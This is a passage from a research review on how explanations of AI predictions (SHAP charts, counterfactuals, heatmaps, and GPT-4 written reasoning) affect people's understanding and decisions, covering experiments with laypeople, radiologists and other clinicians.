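People can also read an explanation correctly and then draw a conclusion it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by showing 200 people explanations of models that predict disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. They judged statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, one chart showed how important each feature was to a diabetes model overall, and participants judged the statement that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

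Participants were best at identifying what an explanation showed when it was a plot of how the prediction changes with two features (85% correct) or a feature-importance chart (68%). With counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure, they were right only about half the time. But they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the plot and the chart, most clearly in comparison with counterfactuals. Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly said that they couldn't tell.

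In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how these mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about "Alex", an applicant who wanted a higher credit-card limit and had received a score of 31. Each person saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how the model's score for one applicant would change if a single feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

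All nine people read correctly what each explanation was meant to show. Their mistakes came when they needed something else:

- **SHAP chart.** Four people thought that the scores showed how the output would respond if a feature changed. One said of three features with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them". This is the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved to be unreliable.
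- **Counterfactual.** Seven people assumed that the features in the smallest successful change were the ones that had mattered most to Alex's score. But software that searches for counterfactuals often leaves out features that applicants can't change, such as age, however much they contributed.
- **ICE curves.** All nine ranked the features by the steepness or shape of their curves. They also assumed that the curves would look the same for other applicants.

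The imaginary bank from the first section shows the problem with ranking features by steepness. Its ICE curve for account balance is a steep line, but an applicant with exactly the average balance gets a SHAP score of zero for that feature.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't tell what follows from them without knowing hidden details of how the software produced them. People who don't know those details make up plausible ones. Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help, even though together they answered every question. One person ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves could be used for ranking. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did little better, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the original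 inference.

The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, it explains why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people. Some saw only a SHAP chart or ICE curves with a short note, some used a version of the chatbot that explained the limits but offered no alternative, and the rest used the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

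| Share of correct answers | No chatbot | Limits explained | Limits explained and alternative shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Chatbot users' scores on answerable questions rose. They would have fallen if the chatbot's repeated mention of limits had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, chatbot users spent six or seven minutes longer studying explanations, so some of the gain may come from practice. The test followed immediately, so it doesn't show how long the lesson lasts. Even with the full version, people gave wrong answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

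Almost all of these participants were laypeople, but data scientists, who are trained in machine learning, also misread the output of explanation tools.

### Predicting the model and judging the case

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) is the best-known test of whether understanding a model helps people judge its predictions. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and only some participants could see the weight on each feature. The researchers adjusted the models and chose the apartments so that nearly all the predictions were the same in every group, which meant that differences in behaviour had to come from how the model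 was presented.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of a two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model was a good idea, they didn't follow it significantly more closely than people using an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden.

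The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

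In the fourth experiment, people who saw the weights still corrected the mistake less, even though nobody guessed the model's prediction first. This suggests that sticking to a correct guess of the model's high price was not the only reason for the difference. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. It was also absent in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible weights gave people too much to look at, so they were less likely to notice the odd combination of rooms.

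Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite case, in which an explanation improved people's estimates without helping them predict the model. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, they asked 236 people about Dutch house prices. One group saw point counterfactuals, which give a single set of changes that would lower the AI's prediction by 50,000 euros, such as a living area of 110 square metres instead of 130. A second group saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, such as 105 to 115 square metres. A third saw SHAP scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

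For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, if any, and estimated the true price. Participants shown intervals made smaller errors than those shown no explanation. The other two explanations had no statistically significant effect. For the next 20 houses, participants saw the prediction and explanation only after estimating both the true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.

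The second task tests understanding of the model more directly than the first, and its results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals improve it. In the first task, people could reduce their errors just by staying closer to the AI's figure, which was usually better than their own. The interval group was, however, more willing to let the AI decide when they had full information about a house. A small improvement in understanding is still possible, since each group had only about 60 people.

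The same ambiguity affects any study that treats accurate estimates as evidence of understanding. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains a predicted house price by taking similar houses and adjusting their prices for each difference, as an estate agent might. The paper presents this as a way to improve understanding of AI decisions, but participants estimated the house's true value, not the AI's prediction. When 25 students thought aloud while using several versions of the system, one described checking whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the suggested price. A person can estimate prices well this way without having any idea what the model would predict for another house.

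Predicting a model's output takes different knowledge from catching its mistakes. Someone who has learned the weight on bathrooms can work out that the model will price the tiny apartment at $1.5 million. To recognize that this price is too high, she also has to know that a third bathroom adds little value to such a small home, and to think of that when she judges the price. If she knows nothing about apartments beyond what the model uses, she could predict every output and still have a $d'$ of zero, because she would be as likely to override a right answer as a wrong one.

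The curve experiment couldn't have revealed this problem. Its simulated AI was always right, so a correct heatmap was informative about both the AI and the true answer. If a real model has learned a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation may teach people a bad rule. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice a flawed rule when an explanation correctly shows it.

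For some purposes, it is enough to be able to predict the model's output. For example, an adviser who tells a refused applicant what to change needs to know how the bank's model will respond, whether or not its predictions about borrowers are correct. But a loan officer deciding whether to override the model needs to know when it is wrong, and a high score on a test of predicting its output is no evidence that she knows this.

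## Experiments on decisions made with explained predictions

Seeing an AI's predictions improves people's decisions much more than adding explanations to those predictions does. Haag (2026) found this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants classified cases alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions accompanied by feature attributions, counterfactuals or example cases.

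A gain of five percentage points means more on a task where everyone scores about the same than on one where scores vary widely. Haag therefore divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individual participants' scores vary:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

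| Comparison | $g$ | 95% interval | Gain if $s$ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| The same, low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points |
| The same, high risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 points |

If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person with explained AI predictions would outscore a randomly chosen person without AI about 64% of the time. They would outscore someone with unexplained predictions between 52% and 53% of the time.

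Even that small advantage may be exaggerated. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias with a checklist designed for randomized trials, which includes, for example, whether the researchers documented how they assigned people to groups. The largest reported benefits from explanations came from the four experiments with a high risk of bias. Without those four, the average benefit falls to 0.07 and could be due to chance.

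The type of explanation made no significant difference. The averages were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals extend about 0.2 in each direction, so one type could still be modestly better than another.

Haag concludes that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the task and on how well the explanation suits it. The pooled data give only limited support for this. Results varied more than chance would predict, but removing five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained AI eliminates most of the extra variation and leaves the average effect at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with the same small benefit, and a few unusual results have to be accounted for separately.

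The analysis covers only classification tasks with right and wrong answers, which excludes tasks such as estimating a house price or choosing a drug dose. It also leaves out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, and experiments that tested whether explanations teach people to do better on later cases.

### Matching the person and the AI

In many early experiments, the AI was much better than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) lists eight earlier studies in which people given the AI's predictions and explanations did not outperform the AI alone. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people with this help scored 75%, 12 percentage points lower than if they had copied all the AI's answers.

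Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged 50 of the beer or book reviews mentioned earlier, where people were about 86% accurate and the AI 84%. Others answered 20 questions from law school admission tests, on which people scored 67% and the AI 65%. The researchers also compared explanations with a prediction plus a confidence score, a stronger alternative than a prediction alone.

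With these changes, people working with the AI did better than either alone. Explanations did not add to the improvement, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

In a pilot study, people were less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes when the software highlighted evidence for both possible answers, but they also benefited less from its correct answers. The main experiment therefore included a version that showed evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below its median. This covered seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews, but it didn't clearly improve on showing the confidence score alone.

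### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. To explain its suggested replacements, it estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

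Some participants saw all this immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, most with no special knowledge of nutrition.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Explained AI at once | Explained AI, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
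| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, thinking first more than tripled the share of right answers and reduced the share of people who copied the mistake from 64% to 48%. But accuracy over all meals was almost the same. This implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct instead of 72%. The designs would be useful where an AI's errors are especially harmful, or where the AI makes more errors than this one did.

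Participants liked the thinking-first designs less, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited from them more. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without them.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered a different account of why people copy an AI's mistakes, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from being right. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations made little difference to overreliance on easy mazes, but on hard mazes, explanations that were easy to check reduced it. Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

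This fits Bansal and colleagues' results. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little work.

### Clinicians with a biased model

A faithful explanation should be especially useful when a model relies on something irrelevant, because it can reveal the mistake. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

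Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap. The researchers also showed predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

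The heatmaps could have alerted clinicians to the bias. For the model biased by age, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and has no bearing on pneumonia. But a clinician would have to notice this, realize that the model was biased, and then find the right diagnosis herself. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased.

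*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. Complementary performance, in which people with AI do better than either alone, is therefore uncommon even where AI clearly helps, and explanations have not generally produced it.

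### Where heatmaps helped

Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found much larger benefits. In one experiment, factory workers inspected images of electronic products for defects. In the other, radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless items even if faults are rare. The factory workers, who made 9,600 assessments, scored 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. The radiologists, who made 5,650, scored 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without.

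One likely reason is that these heatmaps made the answer easy to check. A worker can look at the highlighted part of a product and see whether it has a defect. Jabbour and colleagues also used heatmaps on chest X-rays, but their clinicians had to combine the X-ray with symptoms and laboratory results to decide among several diseases, and no single spot on the image could determine the diagnosis. The participants in Senoner and colleagues' experiments were also already practised at the task, so they knew what a defect or a lesion looks like.

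The heatmaps may instead have simply persuaded people to follow the AI more often, as with the random highlighting on hotel reviews. Distinguishing between the two possibilities requires looking at what people did when the AI was wrong.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a model that screens photos of the retina for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The model divides each photo into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for signs of disease and averages the scores, so the patches with the highest scores show directly what contributed most to the prediction. In photos on which eye doctors had marked the damage, 94% of the highlighted patches contained marked damage, compared with 66% for a post hoc explanation method applied to a standard model.

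Six ophthalmologists then judged 60 photos alone, 60 with the model's prediction and confidence, and 60 with both of these plus boxes around the suspicious patches. The researchers chose the photos so that the model would be right 75% of the time. The doctors were right 61% of the time alone, 76% with predictions and 79% with boxes added. On mild disease, the hardest to detect, their accuracy rose from 48% to 62% to 73%, although the last increase could be due to chance.

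When the model was right, the boxes raised accuracy more than predictions alone did. When it was wrong, neither form of help had a detectable effect on accuracy. So the doctors gained from the boxes mainly by accepting correct predictions. They may still have checked those predictions, since a doctor who sees a tiny bleed inside a box has confirmed the diagnosis. But if the model misses a bleed, the boxes won't help her find it. With only six doctors, three of whom co-wrote the paper, and 15 wrong predictions per set, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

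Other medical studies have found less benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), eye care providers made better referrals with AI than without it, but didn't outperform the AI alone. They followed its advice less often when it came without explanations. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that predictions with heatmaps had little effect on how well clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photos of faces. A review of skin cancer diagnosis, *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, describes an experiment in which clinicians were more confident with explanations than with AI support alone, but no more accurate.

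Ease of checking is a plausible explanation for these differences, but of the experiments described here, only those with mazes directly varied how hard checking was. Nobody has yet done the same with doctors by giving them the same kind of heatmap for a lesion they can see and for a diagnosis they have to infer.

### Whether people look

An explanation can't help someone who ignores it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, an attention test that went wrong showed Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) how often people ignore explanations. They asked people recruited online to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice for each student, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

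In the later part of the study, one explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer. The researchers meant to use it to exclude careless participants, but 87% missed it, even though all had passed an ordinary attention test. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones, and quick decisions were no worse than slow ones, so they weren't simply clicking at random. In the case with the hidden instruction, every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. In general, participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants could have done just as well by always copying its answer without reading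 an explanation.

Hospital staff look at explanations, at least when researchers are present. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) fitted eye-tracking glasses on 16 staff, of whom 12 were ward managers or their assistants and four were nurses. A program predicted how many staff a ward would need and suggested six changes to the shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

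When the suggestions came with reasons, the typical participant spent 24% of viewing time on the suggestions, up from 19%, and 64% on the shift plan, down from 71%. Participants accepted 4.5 of the six suggestions on average, compared with 4.4 without reasons, and were equally confident in their decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan. The reasons may instead have drawn attention away from the plan, where a planner would find out that a suggestion was bad. The experiment didn't measure whether accepting a suggestion was correct, so its results don't show which interpretation is right.

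Showing how uncertain the forecasts were didn't work well either. Participants often misread the shaded bands that marked the range of likely values, and their confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

More attention to the AI doesn't necessarily mean more attention to its explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their prescriptions. Some recommendations were deliberately dangerous.

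Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Doctors looked at the explanations only slightly more, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug stayed far from the unsafe recommendations, but their fluid doses were about as close to the unsafe advice as to the safe advice.

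Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully would not have helped doctors tell the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show what doctors would do with an explanation that revealed the danger. It also shows that doctors' opinions are a poor guide to their behaviour, because their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

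### Wrong explanations of right predictions

An AI can give the right answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations on 136 people identifying birds. Participants first named the species themselves and then saw the AI's answer with an explanation. For about half of them, the explanation was three similar photos from the AI's training data. The researchers counted this explanation as correct if all three photos showed the species the AI had named, and as incorrect if at least two showed something else.

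Incorrect explanations hurt people with little knowledge of birds the most. When shown the photos, they named 49% of the birds correctly if the explanation was correct and 37% if it was incorrect. The AI was right equally often in both cases, but mismatched photos made them reject good advice.

Correct explanations also harmed experienced birdwatchers' decisions. When they had first named the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photos didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photos showed the species the AI had named.

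In this experiment, a mismatch between an answer and its supporting examples did not indicate whether the answer was wrong, because the researchers had made explanations equally likely to be incorrect for right and wrong answers. People used it anyway, much as the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment relied on equally uninformative agreement between two assessments. In everyday use, a mismatch might be a useful warning if a system's examples fail to match more often when its answer is wrong than when it is right. A hospital or bank could measure this before showing examples to its staff.

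Explanations can also change how people see the AI system. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice, with or without feature attributions. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either attitude gave up right answers more often. Perceived transparency had no comparable effects on whether people used the AI to correct their own mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured the attitudes by questionnaire, so the attitudes may be a result of relying on the AI as well as a cause.

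### Time

Explanations could be worth having if they made decisions faster, even if they didn't make them more accurate. In Djoumessi and colleagues' experiment, the ophthalmologists took 15.2 seconds per photo when working alone, 15.9 with the model's prediction and 11.7 with boxes around suspicious patches. The prediction alone saved no time, presumably because the doctors still had to search the whole retina. If they did the three tasks in the order the paper lists them, practice may account for some of the time saved.

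Explanations that take more reading slow decisions down. Spillner and colleagues' participants spent about four times as long on their final choice when they saw a text explanation as when they saw none, and nearly twice as long with coloured highlighting. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings took longer with explained AI than with unexplained AI, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations. Some participants were about equally fast with both. One came to trust the AI enough to check only the awakenings it had flagged and skip the rest of the recording. This saves a lot of time, but anyone who does it will miss every awakening the AI misses.

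## Experiments on decisions made with generated text

With heatmaps and similar cases, readers have to work out for themselves why the evidence supports a prediction. A language model can write out the argument, which makes it easier to follow and perhaps easier to believe. The results of two medical experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this helps doctors. Primary care physicians in one experiment gained less from a written explanation than from a prediction alone, while radiologists in the other gained the most from step-by-step reasoning.

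### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photos of skin in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026 under a new title. Columbia DBMI's account of the published article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the same main figures for lay people as the preprint.

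Each layperson judged 12 photos, six of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and six of harmless moles. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis for each photo, and the researchers chose the photos so that the classifier was right on 10 of them. One group saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a heatmap, three similar photos or a written explanation.

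GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, generated the written explanations. The researchers gave it the photo and the classifier's diagnosis and asked for the reasons in short bullet points. It therefore gave reasons for the diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong, and it had no information about how the classifier had reached it.

Roughly half the participants judged each photo alone and then revised their answer with the AI's help. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

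| Shown with the photo | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points of benefit when it was right and 6.5 points of harm when it was wrong, though each of these differences could be due to chance. But the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 points with the bare diagnosis, and that 11.3-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. So the text made people follow the AI more, and there is no sign that it helped them tell when to follow it.

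Following the AI more was a good policy here because it was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an AI with accuracy $a$, written explanations would change their accuracy by

$$13.4\,a - 21.1\,(1-a)$$

percentage points. The result is positive only if $a$ is above about 61%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would gain 11.7 points from the AI with written explanations and 7.4 from the bare diagnosis. With one that is right half the time, they would lose 3.9 and 3.0 points.

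The gain was also uneven. Across all groups, accuracy with the AI's help rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, which could be chance. The AI mostly reduced false alarms. It didn't clearly help people recognize cancers, which matters more if people who miss a melanoma then don't see a doctor.

Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely described signs that weren't in the photo. More often they used ambiguous features to support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and one of the reasons given was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Some harmless moles are lopsided too. A lay person who saw the lopsided shape in the photo could feel that she had checked the diagnosis when, in Fok and Weld's terms, she had verified an observation but not the answer.

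Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people's accuracy improved about 9 points more with text than with similar photos, and 11 or 12 points more than with a heatmap. Lay people apparently find weak text more convincing than weak pictures. When the AI was wrong, even well-rated text lowered accuracy, by 12 points more than well-rated heatmaps did. Text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy in these cases.

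### Physicians with little room to fall

The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photos, they entered up to three possible diagnoses in order, based only on the photo. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on about 79% of the photos, and with its help the physicians' accuracy rose to 33%.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, and Columbia DBMI describes it as a "firewall". But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay participants started at about 70% and could lose far more. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers measured only correct answers, so to detect these switches they would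 have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

When the AI was wrong, lay people given written explanations lost about 30% of their starting accuracy. The same relative loss would take physicians from 11.5% to about 8%. That drop would have been hard to detect because only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, about half of them gave an unaided answer first, and each saw two or three wrong predictions.

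Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students to check whether the physicians' resistance came from expertise or from the difficulty of the task. They classified participants as "deferential" if their only right answers were on photos that the AI also got right. After adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of skin disease, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

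This measure partly reflects how accurate people are without the AI. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of being wrong on both of two photos that the AI gets wrong. If she is wrong on both, she would usually count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Because the measure counts people as deferential for being wrong, it can't establish that weaker performers rely on AI more, though they may well do so.

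The physicians' caution also limited their accuracy, which would have more than doubled if they had copied the AI's diagnosis every time. They seem to have often listed its suggestion second or third. The share of photos with the right diagnosis anywhere among their three answers rose by 43.5 percentage points, twice the rise in the share they got right with their first answer.

First-answer accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports that clinicians did best without any explanation. That is true of average first-answer accuracy, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, and physicians with heatmaps did best when all three answers are counted. Written explanations did seem to help physicians' confidence match their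 accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The second experiment started with more capable readers. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a published series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

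- **Plain diagnosis.** The prompt asked only for a diagnosis. The output averaged 63 words and gave little or no reasoning beyond the facts of the case.
- **List.** The output named five possible diagnoses, starting with the likeliest, and gave a short reason for each. It averaged 209 words.
- **Step by step.** The output gave one diagnosis and explained how the findings led to it, in 189 words on average.

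Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Compared with working alone, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but both gains could be due to chance.

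However, the three prompts also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, and in 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. One more correct diagnosis out of 20 can raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points if they all follow it. This could account for most of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis, even if the reasoning itself had no effect on them.

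Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the other two. Among cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists scored 94% on these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis. The second approach requires fewer assumptions, but it discards many cases, including those where help could matter most. Radiologists working alone already scored 78% on the remaining cases.

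The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, a measure missing from the skin experiment. The ranges below cover outputs with correct explanations and outputs with incorrect ones.

| GPT-4's output | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 91–94% | 30% |

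Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning works because it helps physicians spot errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them catch mistakes. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often than with the plain diagnosis, even when the reasoning contained errors (94%, compared with 91% when it was correct), so it is doubtful that they were checking each step. They may instead have recognized the right diagnosis when they saw it.

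The list's poor results are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. One patient had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, which is the wrong type of cancer, though the cancer had spread. Radiologists may accept a partly correct diagnosis like this more readily than a completely wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another reason, that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

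GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning overrode 70% of its wrong diagnoses and between 6% and 9% of its right ones, a ratio of at least 7. Because GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, a ratio of 4 would have been enough to match its accuracy if the radiologists had found the right diagnosis every time they rejected a wrong one. They still scored below 80%, so they can have found it in at most about half of those cases. Better explanations of GPT-4's answer wouldn't necessarily help them find the right diagnosis.

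### How far the two experiments disagree

For physicians judging skin photos, adding a written explanation to the diagnosis had an estimated effect of −8.1 points (95% interval −20.7 to +4.4). For radiologists, step-by-step reasoning had an estimated advantage of +7.2 points over the diagnosis alone (interval 0.3 to 14.2). A true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both experiments, so the apparent contradiction may be mostly noise, with some of it due to GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

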